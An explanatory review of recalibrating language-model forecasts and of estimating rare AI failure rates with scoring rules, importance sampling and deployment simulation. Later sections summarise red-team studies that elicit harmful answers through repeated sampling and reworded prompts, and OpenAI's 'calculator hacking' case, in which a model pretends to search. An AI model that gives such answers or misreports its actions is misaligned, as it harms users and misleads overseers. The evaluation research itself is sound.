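| Future-as-a-label-32B, a model trained to forecast | 0.137 → 0.138 | 0.046 → 0.061 |
| Qwen3-32B, on questions from the market Kalshi | 0.238 → 0.251 | 0.097 → 0.148 |
| Qwen3-8B, on questions from Kalshi | 0.258 → 0.258 | 0.116 → 0.146 |

Platt scaling lowered the Brier score of all seven models on the main test, by 0.016 to 0.036. It didn't help any of them tell likely events from unlikely ones. In pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the higher probability to the one that happened 72.3% of the time, both before and after scaling.

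The gains are less impressive beside a forecast of the base rate. Since 83% of the test events did not happen, a forecaster who said 17% every time would have a Brier score of about 0.141. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than that before recalibration and slightly better after it. The human crowd's average forecast scored 0.061, although the crowd may have seen later news. Most of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and the crowd comes from the model's lack of information about the events, which recalibration cannot supply.

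### Why the same method failed elsewhere

Future-as-a-label-32B is a version of Qwen3-32B trained on resolved questions with the log score as the reward. Its calibration error was already below 0.05, so recalibration had little error to remove. Dai and colleagues also used the original form of Platt scaling, which applies the slope to the probability instead of the log-odds and so can't leave every forecast unchanged. For example, if this form keeps 2% and 98% unchanged, it turns 70% into 84%. Part of the harm to the calibrated model may therefore come from this form of scaling, and the log-odds form would have been a fairer test.

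Recalibration can fail when the mix of questions changes, as it did on Kalshi. The data used for fitting included no Kalshi questions, which were mostly about finance, while politics dominated the other two platforms. After recalibration, Qwen3-32B scored 0.251 on Kalshi, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. This is probably because the maps were fitted to questions where most events did not happen, and so lowered most forecasts, while more of the Kalshi events happened. Isotonic regression failed in the same way, raising the calibration error of Qwen3-32B from 0.097 to 0.141.

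### A calibrator that reads the question

The main proposal of Dai and colleagues is the *Beta–Bernoulli Calibrator*, a small language model with one billion parameters. It reads the question together with another model's forecast and returns a whole distribution over the event's probability p. In the simplest version this is a Beta(α, β) distribution, whose mean is

m = α / (α + β).

The mean serves as the corrected forecast. The spread is meant to show how uncertain the calibrator is about p.

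Training minimises the sum of two losses. One comes from the outcome. If p has a Beta distribution with density f(p), the overall chance that the event happens is

∫ p f(p) dp = m.

The loss is therefore −ln m if the event happens and −ln(1 − m) if it doesn't, which is the log score of the mean. The other loss comes from human forecasts. Let h be the histogram of probabilities that people gave for the event. The loss is

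KL(h, Beta(α, β)),

which is small when the calibrator's distribution has the same shape as the crowd's. Metaculus supplies such histograms. Polymarket does not, so the researchers used the range of prices over time instead. In the experiments they replaced the single Beta with a mixture of five, which can have more than one peak.

With Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts as input, the calibrator reached a Brier score of 0.125 and a calibration error of 0.027, averaged over the five best training runs. Platt scaling, which has two parameters, achieved about four fifths of that improvement in the Brier score. The rest required information that a recalibration map lacks. The calibrator reads the question, so it can adjust two 30% forecasts differently, and it raised the ranking figure from 72.3% to 74.2%. On Kalshi, it also lowered the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.228 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.258 to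 0.235 for Qwen3-8B.

Human forecasts account for part of the gain. Without them, the calibrator scored 0.128, almost the same as Platt scaling. In a smaller experiment, training on human forecasts alone worked as well as training on both forecasts and outcomes. This makes sense if the crowd is good, because outcomes are noisy evidence of probability. If an event has a 60% probability, its outcome, counted as 100% or 0%, misses that probability by 40 or 60 points, while a good crowd might miss by five or ten.

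A calibrator trained on a crowd also reproduces the crowd's errors. When the researchers moved every human forecast halfway towards 50% before training, the Brier score rose to 0.157 and the calibration error to 0.174, both worse than for Claude Sonnet 4's uncorrected forecasts.

### What a single outcome cannot reveal

The outcome loss depends on α and β only through the mean, so it cannot determine the spread. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points, respectively. Under both, the event has a 60% probability, so the loss is 0.51 if it happens and 0.92 if it doesn't. Collecting more questions does not help as long as each question has its own p and resolves once. Changing the score doesn't help either, because any score for a yes-or-no forecast depends only on the probability of "yes" and the outcome.

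Two outcomes that share the same p would show the difference, because the chance that both happen is the average of p², which equals the squared mean of p plus its variance.

| | Beta(30, 20) | Beta(3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One event happens | 60% | 60% |
| Both of two events happen | 36% | 40% |
| Exactly one of two events happens | 47% | 40% |

Even then, an evaluator would need about 390 such pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing 47% from 40% at the 5% significance level. Real forecasting questions rarely come in pairs like this, since an event such as an election happens only once.

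Dai and colleagues confirmed the problem in a simulation with 30,000 questions of three types. For questions where the true distribution of the probability p was Beta(50, 10), training on outcomes alone gave Beta(1.4, 0.4), with a mean only 6 percentage points too low but far too wide a spread. Adding simulated human forecasts gave Beta(44.8, 9.1). The simulation assumed that people's forecasts are draws from the true distribution of p, which is in doubt for real crowds. People who read the same news may agree closely and all be wrong. A market price can also hold steady because traders see no reason to change it, even if they don't know the probability precisely.

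On the real questions, the calibrator's errors rose with its stated variance, whereas the language models' own statements of confidence were a poor guide to their errors. The calibrator's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because its errors and variance would tend to rise together even if α + β carried no information. The variance of a Beta distribution with mean m is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1), and the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast is m(1 − m), so both are largest when the forecast is near 50%. A better test would compare the errors of forecasts with the same mean and different spreads. It would find no difference if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

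Outcomes alone can't provide an error bar for the probability of one particular event. A posterior over recalibration maps doesn't have this difficulty, because the same slope applies to every question and each outcome adds evidence about it.

### A borrowed slope that helped one system and not another

Fixed corrections have also had mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* describes a system that searches the news, makes ten forecasts for each question and combines them. Its developers tested several corrections on the average of the ten forecasts, using 498 ForecastBench questions. For any correction "fitted on the same benchmark", they corrected each question's forecast with a version fitted to all the other questions.

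| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| None | 0.1140 | 0.1140 | 0.1140 |

The fixed version multiplies the log-odds by √3, a value from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts. It did nearly as well as a fitted map. A map fitted on a different benchmark gave only about half the gain, so the questions used for fitting mattered here too.

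*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a later paper with one author in common, applied the same slope of √3 to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. The test set had 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions, all published between May and July 2026, and the two groups counted equally. This time recalibration worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

Changing a forecast improves its expected Brier score only if the true frequency is closer to the new value than to the old one. A slope of √3 turns a 70% forecast into 81%, which helps only if the system is so underconfident that more than about 76% of those events happen. If exactly 70% happen, the change worsens the expected score by 0.013.

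The developers of AIA Forecaster say they expected that making its forecasts more extreme would improve them, because language models tend to hedge, for example by saying 60% when 85% would be right. They suspect that training on human preferences causes this. But their own results suggest another explanation, which is that combining forecasts tends to make them underconfident even when each forecaster is calibrated. The slope that would most improve the superforecasters' median forecasts was 1.72, almost exactly √3. The superforecasters are not language models, but their median, like AIA Forecaster's forecasts, combines several opinions. GPT-5.1's forecasts in the later paper appear to have come from single runs, which would need less correction. It was also prompted to give calibrated forecasts and warned that the score would penalise overconfidence.

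Chance could account for some of the difference. The later paper has no significance test for this comparison, but the standard error can be estimated roughly. When a forecast moves by d points, the change in its Brier score has a standard deviation of 2d√(C(1 − C)) across outcomes, where C is the true frequency. If a typical forecast moves by 8 points and C is 20% or 80%, the standard deviation is 0.064 per question. With this test set's weights, the standard error of the average change is about 0.002.

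The worsening of 0.0025 is therefore about one standard error, which is weak evidence that the slope did harm. It is stronger evidence that the slope did not bring a gain as large as AIA Forecaster's 0.0064, which was about two standard errors from zero.

Averaging was a safer way to improve GPT-5.1's forecasts. The mean of ten runs scored 0.1417, an improvement four times as large as the harm from the slope. Fine-tuning a second model to reconcile forecasts on related questions lowered the score to 0.1375. Most of that gain disappeared when the second model saw the forecasts without the reasoning behind them, which gave a score of 0.1476. As with the Beta–Bernoulli Calibrator, the larger improvements came from corrections that used more information than a single number.

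### Forecasts that start from a market price

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tested recalibration on an agent that searches the web, writes down its current probability with the evidence for and against, and revises both after each search. The main test used Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. For the market questions, the prompt included the market price.

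Neither Platt scaling nor a version with a separate offset for each question source produced a statistically detectable overall gain for this model. The paper compares methods on the same questions, which removes the differences in question difficulty that account for 62% of the variation in scores, but 400 questions may still be too few to detect a small gain. The paper also doesn't rule out gains for other models or for some kinds of question.

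Preliminary results for another model, Kimi K2.5, were more positive. The paper reports them on the *Brier Index*,

100 × (1 − √(Brier score)),

where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Around an index of 70, one point is worth about 0.006 on the Brier score.

| Gain in Brier Index for Kimi K2.5 | With market price | Without market price |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.72 | 1.48 |
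| Platt scaling with an offset for each source | 0.98 | 1.80 |

Giving models the market price roughly halved the benefit of recalibration. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the market price is 90%. A model might forecast 70% without the price and 80% with it. Recalibration could lower the expected Brier score by 0.04 for the 70% forecast, but by only 0.01 for the 80% forecast. Because the score depends on the square of the error, halving the error removes three quarters of the possible gain.

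Access to market prices improves weaker models' forecasts much more than recalibration does. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price, and Dominus calculated that the price raised their median Brier Index from 51.5 to 68.1. Copying the price exactly would have given 70.9. A model that forecasts worse than the price it was given needs to learn how much weight to give that price, and a recalibration map can't provide this because its only input is the model's final probability.

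Combining an AI system's forecast with the market price can improve on both. On 1,610 forecasts for more actively traded markets, AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.126 without seeing the price, and the price alone scored 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI system, scored 0.106. Its developers chose the weights that gave the best Brier score and tested them on questions left out of the fit. Each market contributed five forecasts with the same outcome, so the 1,610 forecasts are not all independent.

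### When recalibration is worth trying

Recalibration is most useful for badly calibrated models, because a one-to-one map can only remove miscalibration. It improved the forecasts of Qwen3-8B, which had a calibration error of 0.164, by 0.034, but did not improve those of Future-as-a-label-32B, which had an error of 0.046.

Whether recalibration helps depends at least as much on how well the questions used for fitting match the later ones as on the size of the calibration error. Qwen3-32B had nearly the same calibration error on Kalshi as on the main test, yet Platt scaling helped on one and hurt on the other. An evaluator therefore can't use the calibration error alone to decide whether to recalibrate. The evidence about market prices is more limited, since the direct comparison comes from preliminary results with one model.

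*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, lists among the main needs for future research calibration that holds up when the questions change. Until there is a good general solution, evaluators can test a recalibration map before using it by comparing the recalibrated and uncorrected forecasts on the most recent resolved questions. An intercept is especially suspect if the new questions have a different base rate.

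### Scores without a posterior

None of the recalibration experiments described here used a scoring-rule posterior over corrections. Most chose the single map with the best score on past questions. The Platt scaling maps in the Beta–Bernoulli study minimised the log score, and isotonic regression minimised squared error. The fixed slope of √3 involved no fitting. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, the agent that writes down its beliefs, updates the probability of one event as new evidence arrives, not the weights of competing corrections. The language model makes those updates by its own judgment. Applying Bayes' rule explicitly, with likelihoods estimated by the language model, gave less accurate forecasts.

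A posterior over the same maps would hardly have changed the results of the Beta–Bernoulli study, because the error in estimating two parameters from 1,917 questions lowers the log score by only about 0.0005 points per new question. The posterior would also have failed on Kalshi, because it would have been based on the same mix of questions.

A posterior could have done more for the borrowed slope. Fixing the slope at √3 amounts to a prior that puts all its weight on one value, which no evidence can change. Suppose instead that an evaluator starts with a normal prior centred on √3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The AI system is in fact calibrated and gives every event either 80% or 20%, and the best slope in the sample is 1. With the log score and w = 1, a normal approximation gives these results:

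| Resolved questions | Average slope in the posterior | Correction of an 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 92% |
| 13 | 1.37 | 87% |
| 100 | 1.08 | 82% |

The evaluator would keep most of the borrowed correction while there was little evidence against it, and would have dropped nearly all of it after 100 independent questions. If the system were underconfident, the posterior would instead stay near √3. The experiments with language models have not yet tested whether this approach works better than waiting for enough questions to fit a recalibration map.

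## Can the method correct estimates of rare and severe risks?

A scoring-rule update can correct the estimate of a rare risk once a few failures have occurred, provided the score is sensitive to small probabilities. Without any failures, the data give only an upper bound on the risk. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, any correction has to rely on other kinds of events and on an assumption that nobody can test in advance.

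### What one failure is worth

Suppose an AI system fails on 0.1% of tasks, and a rival estimate puts the rate at 0.01%. Under the log score, the rival's expected penalty exceeds that of the true rate by

0.001 ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014 per task.

Under the Brier score, the excess is (0.001 − 0.0001)², or 0.00000081. Multiplying the odds on the true rate by e³, or about 20, requires 3 units of evidence. With w = 1, that takes about 2,100 tasks under the log score and 3.7 million under the Brier score.

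The gap widens as failures become rarer. In the table, the rival estimate is always a tenth of the true rate.

| True failure rate | Tasks needed, log score | Tasks needed, Brier score | Failures among those tasks, log | Failures among those tasks, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 370 | 2 | 37 |
| 1% | 210 | 37,000 | 2 | 370 |
| 0.1% | 2,100 | 3.7 million | 2 | 3,700 |
| 0.01% | 21,000 | 370 million | 2 | 37,000 |

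Under the log score, each failure multiplies the odds by ten, so about two failures are enough whatever the true failure rate is. When the true rate is 0.1%, a failure under the Brier score multiplies the odds by only 1.0018.

The Brier and log scores give different weights to the same decisions. Suppose an operator shuts a system down whenever its estimated failure probability exceeds a threshold c. An unnecessary shutdown causes a loss of c, and an unprevented failure causes a loss of 1 − c. The Brier score is twice the average loss over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. Estimates of 0.01% and 0.1% lead to different decisions only if c lies between them, and only 0.09% of those thresholds do. The log score is the total loss when each threshold has weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so low thresholds count far more than in the Brier score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) accordingly recommends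 the log score for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

The Brier score is also lenient towards forecasts of zero. If the true probability is p, a forecast of zero is off by only p, so it has a better expected score than any forecast above 2p, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) points out. For a 0.1% risk, a forecast of zero therefore scores better on average than 0.3%. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that nobody should use this score to calibrate forecasts, because it encourages very small or zero probabilities. That advice is sound for rare failures but too sweeping for ordinary questions.

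### Raising the learning rate

An evaluator could keep the Brier score and raise w. At a failure rate of 0.1%, w would have to be about 500 for the posterior to be as wide as the log-score posterior. The evaluator would then need 7,400 tasks to get 3 units of evidence, more than three times as many as with the log score. To get 3 units from about 2,100 tasks, the evaluator would need a w of about 1,700.

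Such a large w makes mistakes more likely. On average, about two of the 2,138 tasks (rounded to 2,100 above) will fail, but often fewer will. With the log score, the update favours the wrong estimate of 0.01% only if there are no failures, which happens 12% of the time. With the Brier score and the larger w, it also favours the wrong estimate after a single failure, which raises the chance of error to 37%. This is because the Brier score favours whichever estimate is closer to the observed frequency in percentage points, and one failure in 2,138 tasks is 0.047%, slightly closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%.

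A w chosen for rare failures also doesn't suit common ones. At a failure rate of 10%, a w of 500 would make the interval about nine times too narrow. The guarantee for arbitrary outcomes would also no longer hold, because it requires a w of at most 1/2. Switching to the log score avoids all of these problems.

The log score makes the update more sensitive to errors in the data. If a grader mislabels a single harmless output as a failure, the odds of a 0.1% failure rate against a 0.01% rate rise tenfold. If the true failure rate is 0.01% and an automated grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, the evaluator will observe a rate of about 0.11%, and about ten of every eleven apparent failures will be false alarms. People should therefore check each apparent failure before it is used in the update.

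### No failures in a thousand trials

If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and a system at that limit would still fail about ten times a day if it handled 10 million requests a day. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 trials are 100 prompts in ten wordings each, and the wording never changes the result, they count as only 100 independent trials and the bound rises to about 3%.

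A Bayesian using the likelihood gets a similar answer with a flat prior, but other priors can change it considerably.

| Prior for the failure rate | Prior mean | Mean after 1,000 clean trials | 95% upper bound after 1,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.010% | 0.009% | 0.027% |

In the last row, the upper bound was already 0.030% before the first trial, so an evaluator who reports 0.027% should say that nearly all of the reassurance comes from the prior.

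With the Brier score, clean trials lower the upper bound on the risk much more slowly. The summed score of a constant forecast p is np², so with a flat prior the posterior is half of a normal curve, and its upper bound is about 1.96/√(2wn). With w = 1, the bound is 4.4% after 1,000 clean trials and reaches 0.3% only after more than 200,000. A larger fixed w doesn't solve this, because the bound still shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. To match 3/n, w would have to grow in proportion to the number of trials.

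### Sizes of loss

For severe risks, the size of the loss can matter more than how often losses occur. The censored likelihood score leaves out the details of a forecast outside a chosen region, so it can focus the update on losses above a threshold. But if none of n losses exceeds the threshold, the summed penalty is −n ln(1 − α), where α is the forecast probability of exceeding it. This penalty depends only on α and is lowest at α = 0. Without observed extremes, the score therefore favours whichever candidate gives them the lowest probability, and it provides no information about how large they would be.

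A few extremes help, but they leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose losses above $1 million exceed it by $1 million on average. Two candidates fit that average:

- an exponential tail, in which one large loss in 180 million exceeds $20 million
- a *Pareto* tail, in which the chance of exceeding x million dollars is 1/x², so that one large loss in 400 exceeds $20 million.

Under the log score, collecting 3 units of evidence takes about 31 losses above $1 million if the exponential tail is right, and about 16 if the Pareto tail is right. If only 1% of tasks cause losses that large, this requires about 3,100 or 1,600 tasks, respectively. Even then, most of the evidence concerns losses of a few million dollars, and the candidate that fits those best may be wrong about much larger ones. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of methods for estimating tails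 from limited data, describes such extrapolations as inherently difficult to evaluate and concludes that theory should play a primary role in assessing new models.

### Finding more failures

As failures become rarer, plain testing soon requires too many samples to be practical. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples. They instead use *importance sampling*, which tests failure-prone inputs more often, then corrects for the oversampling. If a kind of prompt makes up 1% of normal use and 50% of the test, each failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

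Targeted sampling works when failures cluster. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, creating about 100,000 versions of each. On one problem, 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Targeted sampling reduced the number of model runs needed by a factor of up to 156, though for some models and problems the reduction was much smaller. The search can identify where failures cluster only after it finds some, and Kim and colleagues excluded model-problem pairs with too few failures.

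An evaluator can also use targeted samples in a scoring-rule posterior by multiplying each trial's score by its weight. The target stays the same, but the scores are less noisy, so the learning rate, w, should rise. Under the log score, a 156-fold saving corresponds to a w of about 156. A w this high is justified here because each trial carries more information.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its prompts. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then reweight the answers by how likely the original model was to give them. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also show that sampling one answer per prompt can be misleading, because Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313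 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter more than the sampling method. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate of harmful answers across users. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have.

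Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only a model's answers. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones and multiply the probabilities. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they estimated how often a random prompt leads to an answer of at least 20,000 tokens:

0.1 (at least 878 tokens) × 0.1 (at least 1,719) × 0.1 (at least 8,118) × 0.335 (at least 20,000) ≈ 0.03%.

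Each factor after the first is a probability among prompts that passed the previous level. The estimate took 3,700 runs. Plain sampling would have found about one such answer in that many runs. But the prompts were strings generated at random from a small model's vocabulary, and using a different model to generate them changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For one Nvidia model, the rate was 55% with one source of prompts and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating these figures as rates in real use.

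### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour, and study how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They transform each probability p into −ln(−ln p), fit a straight line relating the ten highest values to the logarithm of the fraction of queries with values at least as high, and extend the line to rarer queries.

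As a simplified example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01%. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries multiplies the logarithm of this threshold, ln p, by two thirds, and the straight line implies that each further tenfold increase does the same.

| One query in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
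| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, they saved computing time by measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

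The main method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the worst 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the transformed values.

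The test also did not cover the hardest problem, because the small and large samples came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study changes in the kind of query, and that their large samples were at most 1,000 times as large as the small ones.

A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested, by 1.8 orders of magnitude in one example chosen to illustrate a large error. The method works only if the line stays straight far beyond the data and the small sample includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If a dangerous kind makes up one prompt in 100,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the others.

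The paper's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. This training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. Unlike a recalibration map, it changes the model to fit the forecast.

A scoring-rule posterior over possible lines would give these forecasts an uncertainty range. It wouldn't correct for a kind of prompt missing from the sample, because every line would have been scored on that same sample.

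### Forecasts that developers can check after release

OpenAI now forecasts a model's failure rates before release and compares the forecasts with the rates observed afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. They take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures. Because their main tests use the log score, they avoid forecasting zero for categories with no failures by using a Beta(½, ½) prior.

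According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors arose because the simulation did not match the real software environment closely enough.

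Even the log score gives such a miss surprisingly little weight when it adds up categories of different frequency.

| Behaviour | Forecast per 100,000 | Actual per 100,000 | Excess log score per reply | Excess Brier score per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 0.0007 | 0.0000001 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 0.0010 | 0.0000038 |

A 2.5-fold error in the estimate for a common behaviour worsens the summed score more than a 21-fold error in the estimate for a rare one. An update based on that score would therefore mainly correct the estimates for common behaviours. An evaluator who cares most about rare, severe behaviours should give them extra weight or correct their estimates separately.

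Williams and colleagues also tested something close to recalibration. OpenAI already had failure rates on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. For each category, the researchers fitted a line relating the logarithm of this rate to the logarithm of the real rate across three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. For small probabilities, this is almost the same as Platt scaling. The simulation, which used representative conversations, was more accurate than this correction in six of nine categories. However, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well as the simulation overall.

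OpenAI says the simulation can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. For those, it still relies on targeted tests.

### A suicide-risk model repaired on live data

Hospitals have corrected estimates of rare risks using real outcomes. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran a model live at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from June 2019 to April 2020. At each visit, it used the patient's records to estimate the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. It did not alert clinicians, so its forecasts could not affect the outcomes.

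Developers trained the suicide-risk model on 3,250 suicide attempts and 12,695 adults with no history of attempts, so 20% of the examples were attempts. In live use, 129 attempts followed 115,905 predictions, or 0.11%. The model's estimates were far too high: in settings that did not already screen every patient for suicide risk, it gave 6,517 estimates between 2% and 24%, but only 0.4% of them preceded an attempt.

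Walsh and colleagues fitted a logistic correction to the first five months and applied it to the next five. Spiegelhalter's z statistic, which is usually between −2 and 2 for calibrated forecasts, went from −3.1 in the first period to 1.1 in the second. With so few attempts, this test could easily miss a moderate calibration error. If about half of the 129 attempts fell in the second period, chance alone would typically change that count by about 12%.

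The repair was possible because the hospital kept seeing similar patients, outcomes were known within 30 days, and dozens of suicide attempts occurred in a few months. A correction for one place may still not suit another. The model ranked patients fairly well across the medical centre, but in the psychiatric setting it was barely better than chance at telling who would attempt suicide, which recalibration can't fix.

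### Catastrophes that happen at most once

A hospital sees enough suicide attempts across its patients to score its forecasts of them, but an unprecedented catastrophe has no such record. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. If the year passes safely, updating with the log score shifts the odds between the two forecasters by less than 1%. If the catastrophe happens, the odds shift tenfold toward the first forecaster, but too late to help prevent it.

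Evaluators can instead score forecasts of many different rare events. If a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 2,100 unrelated events, evaluators can use the outcomes to distinguish a true average of 0.1% from 0.01% about as well as they could with 2,100 trials of one system. This tests how well the forecaster handles rare events in general. It supports a correction for a particular catastrophe only if that catastrophe is similar enough to the events scored.

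Another option is to score forecasts of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. If an AI system attempts something dangerous in 0.1% of tasks and its safeguards miss 1% of test attacks, multiplying gives a 0.001% chance per task that a dangerous attempt gets past the safeguards. But real attempts may be harder to catch than the tests. If the safeguards miss half of them, the chance is 0.05%, or 50 times higher, even though both original estimates were accurate.

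### Borrowing a correction from ordinary questions

The most ambitious proposal is to learn a recalibration map from ordinary questions and apply it to estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a system is underconfident and that the best slope for the map is 1.5, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 1.7.

| Slope | Correction of a 70% forecast | Correction of a 0.1% forecast |
|---|---|---|
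| 1.3 | 75% | 0.013% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 0.003% |
| 1.7 | 81% | 0.0008% |

The interval makes little difference to a 70% forecast, but it spans a 16-fold range at 0.1%. The correction cuts the 0.1% estimate by a factor of about 30, even though the ordinary questions may have included no forecasts that low. If the system hedges its election forecasts but not its estimates of catastrophic risk, the evaluator will have replaced a sound estimate with one that is much too low.

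Write m(s) for the corrected probability when the system states s. The transfer assumes that

P(Y = 1 | X = s, the event is an unprecedented catastrophe) = m(s).

Catastrophes and ordinary events with the same stated probability must be equally likely to happen. The map must also stay accurate at values far below those used to fit it. Ordinary questions can't test the first condition, however many resolve.

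Predictions can be poorly calibrated even after a smaller change of subject. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* tested a Swedish tool on 16,130 people who had come to an English hospital after self-harm. The tool and the outcome were the same, but the number of people who died by suicide was only 56% of the number the tool predicted.

AI forecasters may have similar trouble. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in a test about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy, than on traditional ones. Alexander also writes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, though some experts dispute that there is a problem. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem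 (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. A slope of 1.5 taken from other subjects would have lowered this to 1.2%, making an underestimate worse.

An evaluator who still wants to borrow a correction can account for the doubt by giving catastrophes their own offset on the log-odds scale. If the offset has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the 95% range for a small probability runs from about a seventh of the borrowed estimate to seven times it, even if the slope is known exactly. Resolved questions about elections and markets can narrow the range for the slope, but not the range for the offset, which depends only on the prior.
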